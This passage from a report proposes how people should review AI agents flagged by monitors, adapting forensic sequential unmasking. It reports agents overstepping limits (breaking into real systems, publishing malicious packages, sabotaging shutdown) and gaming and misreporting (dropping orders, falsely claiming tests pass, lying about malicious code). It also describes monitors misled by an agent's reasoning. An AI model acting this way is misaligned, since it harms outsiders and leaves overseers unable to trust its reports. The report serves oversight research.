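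Palisade's researchers replied with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), which tested more models and wordings. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere, in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied with the wording and with where the instruction appeared. Ambiguity therefore explains the results for the models and prompts that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but not every case of shutdown resistance. A reviewer can't assume the innocent explanation holds for a new model without checking.

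### Honest failure with a perfect score

An agent's mistakes can also look like dishonesty. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent reconciles orders with delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. It can also get the same score by making mistakes.

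In one illustration, three scripted runs each scored 100% although only half the orders were right. In the first run, the agent worked on all six orders but made errors in three. In the second and third, it finished only three orders, then dropped the rest in one run and ticked all six in the other. To label such runs, Kezendirane re-executed the recorded actions, undid the suspicious step and recalculated the score. The score fell to 50% for both cheating runs and stayed at 100% for the honest first run.

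A reviewer who read only the final reports could easily mistake the honest agent for the dishonest one, because the honest agent's report overstated its accuracy, while the report of the agent that dropped three orders was literally true. Kezendirane defined a condition in which monitors would see only the task and the final report, but published no scores for it, so the study doesn't measure how much the full action log improved their verdicts. The log did clearly add the information needed to tell the runs apart.

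Giving a monitor more evidence than the log didn't always help. Using one prompt and the log alone, a small monitor caught 10 of 14 attempts to cheat and wrongly flagged 10 of 35 honest failures. When it also received a list of the changes each action made, it caught 13 attempts but flagged 20 honest failures. With the same prompt, a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged only one honest failure with or without the list, but adding the list reduced its catches from 10 to 6.

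The two monitors also failed in opposite ways on a form of cheating that no prompt had named, in which the agent raised its score by adding and completing orders outside the task. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. The small monitor, working from the log, flagged all 25 and none of the 25 honest runs used for comparison, but every explanation falsely claimed that the agent had removed orders. A reviewer who checked only that explanation would find that no orders had been removed and might dismiss a real case of cheating.

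In a larger set of runs by a weak agent, 160 of 162 honest failures left the score below the agent's real progress, because it had done work but forgotten to mark it complete. This is consistent with incompetence, which should produce errors that don't reliably favour the agent. However, Kezendirane's labels show only how the conduct affected the score and cannot separate deliberate gaming from confusion. The judges were also all models.

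### Incidents that came to light late

One example of explaining away comes from capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests where an agent tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during such exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

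The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations after its assigned target shut down.

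Anthropic found these three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI search, which missed some transcripts that should have been included. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe.

The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that the company's answers to his earlier questions were insufficient. He pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and complained that outsiders couldn't check its assurances without the logs.

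Two days before the letter, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A week after the letter, the company published a long assessment and the Mythos 5 transcript, and said that METR would investigate independently. That answered part of Casar's complaint about the logs.

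None of these accounts describes a person who read one of the transcripts and dismissed it, so the delay doesn't prove that reviewers explain misbehaviour away. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: nobody was monitoring the tests. Casar's letter mentions a closer example at OpenAI, where a team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May but nobody escalated its significance. The letter doesn't say why, and the team may have lacked information or a clear duty to report.

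### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

The July disclosure is better evidence of explaining away than the delay is. In it, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets believing they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September. It conceded that it had been too quick to treat the models' statements as proof of their beliefs, and blamed a rushed preliminary analysis. The first reading also suited the company, since a faulty network is less worrying than a faulty model, but there is no evidence that this influenced anyone.

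Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had classified about 1% that way and described 72% as part of the simulation. It did not address whether the rest were real or simulated.

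Some of that gap has an innocent explanation. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the agent in the run wrote whatever came up. The agent had also read instructions saying there was no internet access, so it had fair reason to expect a simulation. Under Bayes' rule, a well-founded expectation can remain reasonable despite evidence that looks real in isolation. But as the evidence accumulated, the agent did not respond as someone with an honest expectation would. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted the run and the model conceded some chance of real harm, they asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of those cases, it retracted the concession and said the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

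Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Ambiguity about permission therefore explains a good part of the model's behaviour, though Anthropic still considered it reckless to attack a real system on an assumption it hadn't checked.

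The research model tried to find out whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. It later stopped after recognising the name of a real company, but this is weak evidence of moral restraint, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when researchers replaced the name with an invented one, so stopping did depend on evidence that the company was real. When researchers changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time, soon after losing its target. This suggests that the model was taking shortcuts under pressure to finish, not that it wanted to break into anyone's systems.

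Anthropic judged the incidents misaligned even though it found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The faults it named were recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found hints that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state. The tools it used can produce plausible but false descriptions, and Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own.

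The simulation claim misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same reasoning could also mislead a human reviewer, so it matters when she reads it.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 attacks

A separate incident gave researchers outside Anthropic a chance to test the simulation explanation. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running its own capture-the-flag tests and had deliberately allowed internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved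 in the test, and used a fake account to press for its approval. When someone pointed out the problem, it called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add it again.

The transcript alone supports a finding that the agent meant to deceive whoever was reading. Its false statements served the goal of getting the code accepted, and they changed as new obstacles appeared. If the agent believed the maintainer was simulated, that would affect whether it meant to hurt a real person, but the false statements would be just as deliberate.

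Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes UK AISI's researchers as unsure in August "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario". AISI also accepted that its test design was partly to blame. XenoSpectrum reports that some exercises mistakenly banned the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions.

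In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published AISI's replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They stopped the recorded run just before the agent submitted the malicious code and had the agent's work condensed into a summary, as is routine for long-running agents when their memory fills up. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. They ran each of nine versions 25 times. Separately, they asked the agent whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

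The next table sets their main results beside those from Anthropic's replays of the earlier Mythos 5 incident.

| Change made in the replay | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: clues that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
| Anthropic: a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
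| Anthropic: a reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Anthropic: the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| AISI: 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Continued in all 25 runs |
| AISI: the same, plus a section forbidding the attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, yet it attacked as often as before. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. An aim to harm real people is no better an explanation, because the agent usually stopped when someone forbade the attack and every step served the exercise. The remaining explanation is that the agent took shortcuts with little regard for who got hurt.

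The 22 runs in which the agent obeyed the prohibition are as informative as the three disobedient runs that Järviniemi and colleagues stress. The 22 runs show that the agent responded far more to prohibitions than to facts about whom it would hurt, so clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of the damage. With only 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

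The two investigations seem to disagree about whether Mythos 5 stops when it learns that a target is real. Anthropic stated outright that the target was real in the latest tool result, before the agent had committed to its plan. AISI put its clarifications in a summary, after the agent had prepared the attack, and counted further preparation as continuing. Anthropic's reminder also lost more than half its effect within three turns. An agent may be harder to stop once it has started on a plan, which would explain both results.

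Mythos 5 was not the only model to do this. In the AISI replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

### How far the evidence shows motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models to explain why they thought the maintainer was real or simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged invalid and counted how often each appeared. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such a file. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that this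 attack was the only solution left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

Every invalid argument pointed towards a simulation, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of motivated reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the maintainer was real. Arguments for the true answer tend to be better than arguments for a false one, so an unbiased but careless reasoner would also make most of its bad arguments for the false answer. The researchers also knew the answer when they listed the invalid arguments. A fairer test would include exercises with a simulated maintainer, to check whether the model makes equally bad arguments that he is real.

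Their comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. As the task went on, it also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, without evidence to support the change. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the agent finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single root cause.

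### When the agent suspects a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can excuse bad conduct, but it can also make good conduct less reassuring. In a larger AISI evaluation of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models look much better behaved, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

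XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic says better alignment training may have caused the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Neither has an experiment that settles the question. Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

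In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. An attack on someone the agent correctly believes is fictional is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person, although it still broke the rules of the exercise. AISI therefore left that model out of its main comparison of statements and behaviour.

Reviewers of ordinary work will also see agents claim to be in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model treated its situation as simulated in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, which was real work. They recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. A reviewer can usefully ask whether the agent had good grounds for the claim, whether it checked, and whether it changed course when those grounds no longer held.

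An agent's stated reason for stopping can also be informative. In the larger evaluation, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or outside the task. A reviewer who records only the outcome would treat these cases alike.

### Designing a replay that can change a verdict

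Most flags will never justify a replay, but a finding of deception that could lead to retraining often will. Based on these investigations, this report proposes that the team write down what each rival explanation predicts before running anything, since almost any result can seem to fit a favoured explanation afterwards. The team should also replay the unchanged run, because the original may have been unusual. The research model's decision to stop, taken alone, would have made it look much better than the replays did.

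Where the team inserts a change matters almost as much as the change itself. A correction just before the act tests whether the agent will obey it, while an earlier one tests whether the agent keeps obeying after several turns of its own work. Replays that start late in a run also include the agent's earlier misconduct, which it may continue. The team can also clear an agent too easily if it runs only a few replays. If 25 replays produce no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

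Rates of harmful behavior measured in replays do not carry over well to other situations. In Anthropic's simulated version of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30% of runs. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The tasks and the definitions of harm differed, so neither figure is the rate at which these models misbehave in real use. Comparisons between runs of the same replay that differ in a single feature carry over better.

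Without a replay, the reviewer should claim only what the transcript supports. For the deleted test, she could write that the agent removed the test and falsely reported success, that its reasoning shows it knew about the removal, and that the transcript does not show whether it meant to mislead the user or summarised carelessly. That finding is enough for the developer to restore the test and correct the report.

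## Setting the order in which the reviewer sees the evidence

The developer can choose the order in which a reviewer reads the evidence. The order matters because one item can affect how she interprets the next, as seems to have happened when the first FBI examiner saw Mayfield's prints.

Forensic scientists address this problem with a method called sequential unmasking. The examiner judges the evidence itself, records her judgment, and only then sees other information in a set order.

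### How the method developed

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed the method for DNA analysts. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous sample in whichever way fits the suspect.

Under their procedure, the analyst starts with the crime-scene sample alone. She records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed something. She also lists the variants that would include or exclude a person as a contributor. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim, and works out what is left. Next she calculates how common a matching profile would be in the population. She sees the suspects' profiles only after writing all this down, so she can't adjust her criteria to fit them.

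The procedure needs a case manager, who knows the whole case and decides what the analyst sees and when. The case manager also chooses which tests to run, since that can depend on facts the analyst shouldn't know while interpreting the results. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers might inadvertently reveal information to analysts, and suggested a formal barrier between the two roles.

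Analysts could still change their first reading as often as they liked, as long as they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits changes after the analyst has seen the suspect's sample. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let analysts add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

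The laboratory could also make the limit on revisions depend on the examiner's confidence. She would record how sure she is of each judgment before she sees the suspect's sample. She could later revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but the laboratory would either require another examiner to review any change to a confident judgment or forbid such changes. Forbidding them would also stop her from correcting real oversights, which the suspect's sample sometimes reveals. If the first analysis is full of low-confidence judgments, the 2015 letter suggests that several examiners assess the evidence independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the suspect's sample. The letter lists these options without choosing between them.

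According to Dror, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of what the inspector general found about the Mayfield case.

In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the method to cover work that doesn't involve comparing two samples, such as pathology and digital forensics. Their version ranks each piece of information by its biasing power (how strongly it might push someone towards a particular conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who is reading it) and its relevance (how essential it is to the task). The examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

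*Operation makalu air crash*, a paper about identifying the victims of a plane crash from their teeth, has examples of how evidence differs in biasing power, objectivity and relevance. Asking a family whether the dead person had the upper right tooth extracted is strongly biasing because the question suggests the answer. A photograph of the teeth is more objective than a dentist's chart of them. Records of fillings and crowns are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

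### The worksheet

Dror and Kukucka left laboratories to work out how to apply their criteria in practice. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet, mainly for case managers and the staff who receive new cases. For each piece of information, the user writes down what it is and where it came from, then rates it from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. High ratings mean the examiner should see the information late or never. The user also explains the ratings and describes what the laboratory will do to limit the information's influence.

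Quigley-McBride and colleagues filled in a sheet for the Mayfield case as an example. The fingerprint database had produced a ranked list of candidates, which an examiner needs but which can bias her. They suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner compares them in random order, records her conclusion and then sees the original ranks and scores. If she changes her mind because of these, she has to document and justify the change.

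They also suggest ratings for 16 kinds of information. All but the crime-scene sample itself score 4 or 5 for biasing power, so that scale does little to order the information. Relevance separates the items much better. A suspect's fingerprint is strongly biasing (4) but essential to a comparison (1 for irrelevance), while a confession is even more biasing (5) and irrelevant to the comparison (5).

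The ratings are judgments informed by research, not measurements. Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe all the studies behind the ratings as demonstrating an effect, but three of them, Hall and Player's experiment and two by Kerstholt's team, found no effect on examiners' conclusions. A laboratory can also set cut-off ratings above which an examiner never sees the information, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave the choice of cut-offs to others.

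### Does the order reduce bias?

In a reply to the 2008 proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how common bias was among DNA analysts, and that laboratories adopting the procedure would have no way of knowing whether it had done any good. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, then reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited and found that several had tested only students and others had conflicting results. In one of them, by Schiffer and Champod, 48 forensic science students analysed crime-scene fingerprints in much the same way whether or not they had seen the suspect's print or read about the case.

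Krane and colleagues answered with more detail about Miller's 1984 handwriting experiment. Its 12 participants were part-time students, but four already testified in court as document examiners and the other eight had finished their training. Six participants received potentially biasing information about the case and then compared forged cheques with one suspect's handwriting. Four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures, one was undecided, and one correctly ruled the suspect out. The other six received no such information and had handwriting from three suspects. All six correctly ruled out all three suspects.

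That result favours withholding information, although the number of suspects could also explain it. A reviewer's screen would mostly delay information rather than withhold it, and the result does not show whether delay helps. The experiments on fingerprint examiners and pathologists described earlier do not show this either, because they tested whether context influences experts, not whether a different order protects them. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes the expanded method as effective at any point in an analyst's work, but cites no test of it.

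Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, ran what they believe was the first such test in criminal risk assessment. They asked 308 people, most with no experience of such work, to score a fictional sex offender on part of a standard risk scale. Everyone then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk of reoffending, and said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. One group saw only the facts needed for the scale. The other two also read about behaviour that made the man look dangerous, such as a lack of empathy with his victim, one group before scoring and the other after.

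Almost half (48%) of those who never saw the extra details departed from the score, almost always upwards. The share was 76% among those who read the details first and 72% among those who read them afterwards. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the order made no difference as if delaying the details reduced the bias. But with about 100 people in each group, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so delay could have removed around half of the 28-point bias or made it slightly worse.

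*Blind to the Truth?* describes a similar experiment in which 467 people scored a victim's statement on four fixed criteria and then judged its overall credibility. The context didn't affect their scores on the criteria, regardless of when they saw it. It strongly biased their overall judgment, and seeing it later didn't reduce that bias.

Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride criticised the risk-assessment experiment, pointing out that the expanded method removes irrelevant information instead of delaying it, that real assessors don't learn the correct score, and that the experiment couldn't show how anyone's thinking had changed. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so complete removal is often unrealistic. They agreed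 that other parts of the method, such as documenting changes, still need testing.

The largest experiment on professionals gives a further reason for caution. For *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) recruited 252 people through an association of American medical examiners and gave them four cases of death from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, along with a story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy photographs before this context, and others saw them after it. Participants gave a verdict after each part and could not change it later.

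Verdicts shifted by 45% when the context came second and by 16% when the autopsy came second. These figures compare group totals, so they leave out changes that cancelled each other out. The study's counts of final verdicts show that the order mattered, although Dror and colleagues conclude that the context was strong enough here to override the autopsy in either order.

| Context suggested | Final verdicts that agreed, context first | Final verdicts that agreed, context last |
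|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% of 132 | 68% of 138 |
| Homicide | 59% of 140 | 80% of 124 |

Participants agreed with the context more often when they saw it last. Almost half the possible answers are missing because many people dropped out, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference doesn't prove bias, because how a person died depends partly on the circumstances, and the autopsy of a single gunshot wound may show little about who fired. But it suggests that saving the most persuasive material until last could give it more influence over the final verdict.

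No experiment has tested the whole method, including recorded confidence and limits on changes, on experts doing their normal work. The available tests suggest that setting the order of evidence protects only the judgment a reviewer makes before she sees the biasing material. A developer that discards that judgment and uses her final one loses most of the benefit.

### A proposed order for flags

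The following order is a proposal that nobody has tested on people who review AI flags. The ratings are those that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for the nearest forensic equivalent, and choosing that equivalent is a matter of judgment.

| Material | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Nearest forensic equivalent | When to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, permissions, actions and tool results | 1 | 2 | 1 | Clear crime-scene sample | First |
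| Agent's written reasoning | 4 | 4 | 1 | Suspect's sample | Second |
| Monitor's score, category and reason | 4 | 4 | 3 | Database rankings | Third |
| Model's identity and general history | 4 | 4 | 5 | Suspect's background | Last |
| Colleagues' opinions | 4 | 3 | 5 | Another examiner's decision | Last |
| Release date and other stakes | 5 | 1 | 5 | Knowing that a case depends on the result | Never |

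The task, permissions and actions come first because every other question depends on them. They are also the most objective evidence, since reviewers will seldom disagree about whether the agent deleted a file. The agent's messages to the user belong with them because sending a message is an action.

The agent's reasoning is just as relevant, because it may be the only direct evidence of what the agent was trying to do. But it is the agent's own account, and a reader can easily adopt it, as METR found with its AI analysts. A reviewer who already knows what happened can check the account against the record. Reasoning and actions alternate in most transcripts, so the software would have to hide the reasoning until the reviewer has recorded her first judgment.

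The monitor's output comes third because it is mostly an interpretation of material the reviewer has already seen. It still has some relevance because the monitor may have flagged a passage she missed. The only part of the output she sees from the start is the locations of the marked passages.

The model's identity, its general reputation and colleagues' opinions strongly bias the reviewer and provide almost no information about this run. If the model has a specific, measured habit that bears on the evidence, such as printing a green tick after nearly every task, the reviewer should learn of it at the start, without the model's name.

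The reviewer answers the same three questions at each stage: what the agent did, whether it had permission, and why it did it. She gives a confidence figure for each answer. For the question about intent, she assumes even odds before reading, so that her figure reflects only the evidence. Whoever decides what to do about the agent then combines her figure with the base rate and the monitor's score.

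Given the experimental results on late information, the figure the reviewer records before seeing the monitor's output should be the default verdict. She can change it later only by citing a passage in the record that she had overlooked or misread. She can add observations at any stage but can't delete earlier ones.

A reviewer who records an early figure might be reluctant to abandon it. The death investigators readily gave up their recorded verdicts, though, so this reluctance may be the smaller risk.

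Software can handle much of the case manager's work, such as hiding material and releasing it after each entry. A person who isn't judging the case should still decide what counts as relevant and answer the reviewer's questions. A language model could help find documents, but if it also chose which ones the reviewer saw, its selection might convey the monitor's assessment of the case.

### One deleted log file

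Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program, run the tests and remove any temporary files. One of the 212 tests fails. The agent deletes the log file that records the failure, changes the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. In its final message, the agent reports that all tests pass but doesn't mention the earlier failure or the deleted log. The monitor flags the agent's run.

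The reviewer sees the task, the permissions, the actions and the tool results. She is practically certain that the agent deleted the log. She is less sure whether it was allowed to, so she asks the case manager whether such logs are temporary files. The case manager finds a project document that says to keep logs for 30 days, and confirms that the agent never opened it. The deletion therefore broke a rule that the agent had no apparent reason to know about.

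She first estimates a 60% probability of intent. The agent deleted the log seconds after the failure and left 11 older logs in the same folder, which looks selective, but the user had asked for a tidy folder.

She then reads the agent's reasoning, where it wrote that the disk was nearly full and that it had to delete the largest log before it could run the tests again. An agent that wanted to hide the failure could have written the same thing, so this statement alone shouldn't change her figure much. But it gives her a claim to check, and hundreds of lines earlier, in tool results she had skimmed, she finds a warning that the disk is 98% full. The failing test had filled the deleted log with repeated error messages, and a file listing shows that it took up three gigabytes, while the other 11 logs were tiny.

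She is justified in lowering her estimate to 20%, because two facts that don't depend on the agent's word explain the detail that had made her suspicious. She judges the two facts together to be six times as likely if the agent was making room as they would be if it was hiding the failure. This lowers her odds of concealment from 3:2 to 1:4, or 20%.

Next she sees the monitor's score (0.91), its category ("concealment"), and its written reason, which is that the agent destroyed evidence of a failed test and then reported success. Her form already lists the deletion and the incomplete report, so she has no new passage to cite and leaves the figure at 20%.

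Finally, she learns which model ran. Another team confirmed last month that this model had deceived a user, and a colleague remarks that it is covering its tracks again. She now finds the disk explanation too convenient and asks to raise the figure back to 60%. This increase is unjustified because the record of this run has not changed. The software logs her request and keeps the figure at 20%.

| Material just shown | Entry on the form | Chance that the agent meant to hide the failure |
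|---|---|---|
| Task, permissions, actions and tool results | Deleted the log of the failed run; left 11 others; final message omits both the failure and the deletion. Rule against deletion exists, but agent had not seen it. | 60% |
| Agent's reasoning | Says it needed disk space. Confirmed by disk warning and file sizes, both overlooked earlier. | 20% |
| Monitor's output | No fact that is not already on the form. | 20% |
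| Model's identity, history and colleague's opinion | Asked for 60%; cited no passage. Change refused. | 20% |

The colleague could have given her a good reason to change the figure by pointing to a line where the agent also erased the failure from a test history that took up almost no space. The need for disk space would not explain that erasure. She could then have looked up the line, cited it and raised her figure.

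Refusing the change affects whether the developer acts. In the invented queue of 1,000 flags, the odds of deliberate concealment are 1 to 19 before anyone reads the transcript. A reading of 20%, made from even odds, divides those odds by four, which leaves a 1.3% chance. A reading of 60% would have given 7.3%. If the developer treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it acts on anything above 2%, so the colleague's remark would have led it to act when the evidence didn't support doing so.

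The person deciding can still count the model's record once, preferably as a measured rate, when estimating the odds before reading the evidence. Somebody should tell the user about the failed run and the missing log, whatever the decision about intent.

### Why this is not blind review

One objection to hiding context from reviewers is that an agent's actions make no sense without it. Forensic researchers have made a similar complaint about hiding information from examiners. Open University's *CSI* describes a rape and murder case in which detectives told the laboratory to test the evidence only for semen, and the examiners missed blood that later proved crucial. Some researchers have concluded that too little context may do more harm than biasing context.

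The method controls when a reviewer learns something, and she gets most of what she needs at the beginning. The user's instructions, the project's rules, the failed tool calls and the code that grades the task are all context, and the proposed order puts them first. Dror and colleagues similarly argue that death investigators should think about the order in which they consider information, without losing anything they need. Krane and colleagues also did not want analysts to be ignorant of facts that would help them get reliable results from a sample.

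In the case of the missed blood, however, the detectives had decided in advance what the laboratory would find useful. A case manager could make the same mistake, so the reviewer should be able to ask for anything, and the case manager should record each request and the reason for any refusal. If reviewers keep asking for the same document, it probably belongs at the beginning.

Some relevant facts will also turn up late. For example, a colleague might know that a faulty tool deletes logs by itself, which would clear the agent. The case manager should turn a tip like this into a question about the record ("Did the agent or the tool issue the deletion?") and give the reviewer the relevant lines, so that she gets the fact without the colleague's opinion of the case.

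### What nobody can hide

Some evidence is biasing in itself. The 2015 letter gives the example of handwriting and voice samples, because an examiner studying the shape of the letters or the sound of the voice can't help taking in the words. An agent's code comments and file names can have the same effect. A script called "hide_errors" will affect how the reviewer interprets everything she reads afterwards, even if it only tidies the display. Renaming the file would remove evidence that she may need. The most she can do is note when she saw the name and check what the script does.

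An experienced reviewer may also recognise a model from its style, or realise from the task that the run was a colleague's test. She should record her guess when it occurs to her, so the developer can later compare the verdicts of reviewers who recognised the model with the verdicts of those who didn't. If she has already heard about the case, somebody else should judge it.

No procedure can withhold from reviewers what they already believe. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, nearly half of the people who had seen only the relevant facts still rated the offender as more dangerous than the scale did. Many of them said they expected sex offenders in general to reoffend more often. A reviewer who thinks that all agents scheme, or that none do, will start every transcript with that belief.

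### The cost in reviewer time

Ostrum thought that a remedy for a problem nobody had measured might create worse problems. Krane and colleagues replied that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost", so laboratories shouldn't wait for proof that they need it. The added burden may well be small for a DNA laboratory that already interprets the crime-scene sample before comparing it with anyone's profile. But using sequential unmasking in flag review would require new software, a case manager and more of the reviewer's time.

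If the extra entries and checks added 20 minutes to each case, the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week would take about 17 more hours. That is nearly half of one person's working week, not counting the case manager's time. A company that couldn't add staff would have to read fewer transcripts, and the unread ones might contain more errors than the procedure prevents.

A developer could reserve the full procedure for cases in which a finding of intent would have serious consequences, such as retraining a model or delaying its release. In other cases, the reviewer could read the task and actions, record her judgment as a single number, and then open everything else. This shorter version adds perhaps two minutes to the review and keeps the most valuable part of the procedure, which is that she makes her own judgment before seeing the monitor's.

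### Stopping an agent before judging it

A reviewer who faces a live alert has no time for these stages, but she can decide whether to pause the agent without knowing why it acted. That decision depends on how much harm the agent could do while people read the transcript and how easily the company could undo a mistaken pause.

Suppose the alert about the log file had arrived while the agent was still working. The agent had just deleted a record that nobody could restore, and it could still delete files in a folder of invoices. Those facts would justify pausing it, whether it deleted the record to hide a failure or to free disk space.

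The standard of proof for a pause can be very low. In the invented queue, 5% of flags are genuine, so a flag alone would meet the 2% threshold used above. The software could then pause the agent automatically and leave a person to decide when it can restart.

The person who stops an agent should record the time, what she had seen and what harm she wanted to prevent, and leave the question of intent blank. She should also preserve the state of the machine as well as the transcript. In the log-file case, the nearly full disk is the best evidence of why the agent acted, and an engineer who cleared space before restarting would destroy that evidence.

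Someone else should judge intent later, starting with the task and the actions. The case manager should not tell this reviewer who stopped the agent or why until she has recorded her figure. In a small team, the same person may have to do both jobs. The developer then shouldn't treat her verdict as independent of the monitor's.

The developer should also judge a pause by what the person who ordered it knew at the time. If the developer counts every harmless case as a mistake, the people on duty will learn to wait for proof of intent. And if a team lost a day's work because of the pause, the person who ordered it may want the agent to be guilty, which is another reason for someone else to decide the case.

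## Using a second reader who does not know the first verdict

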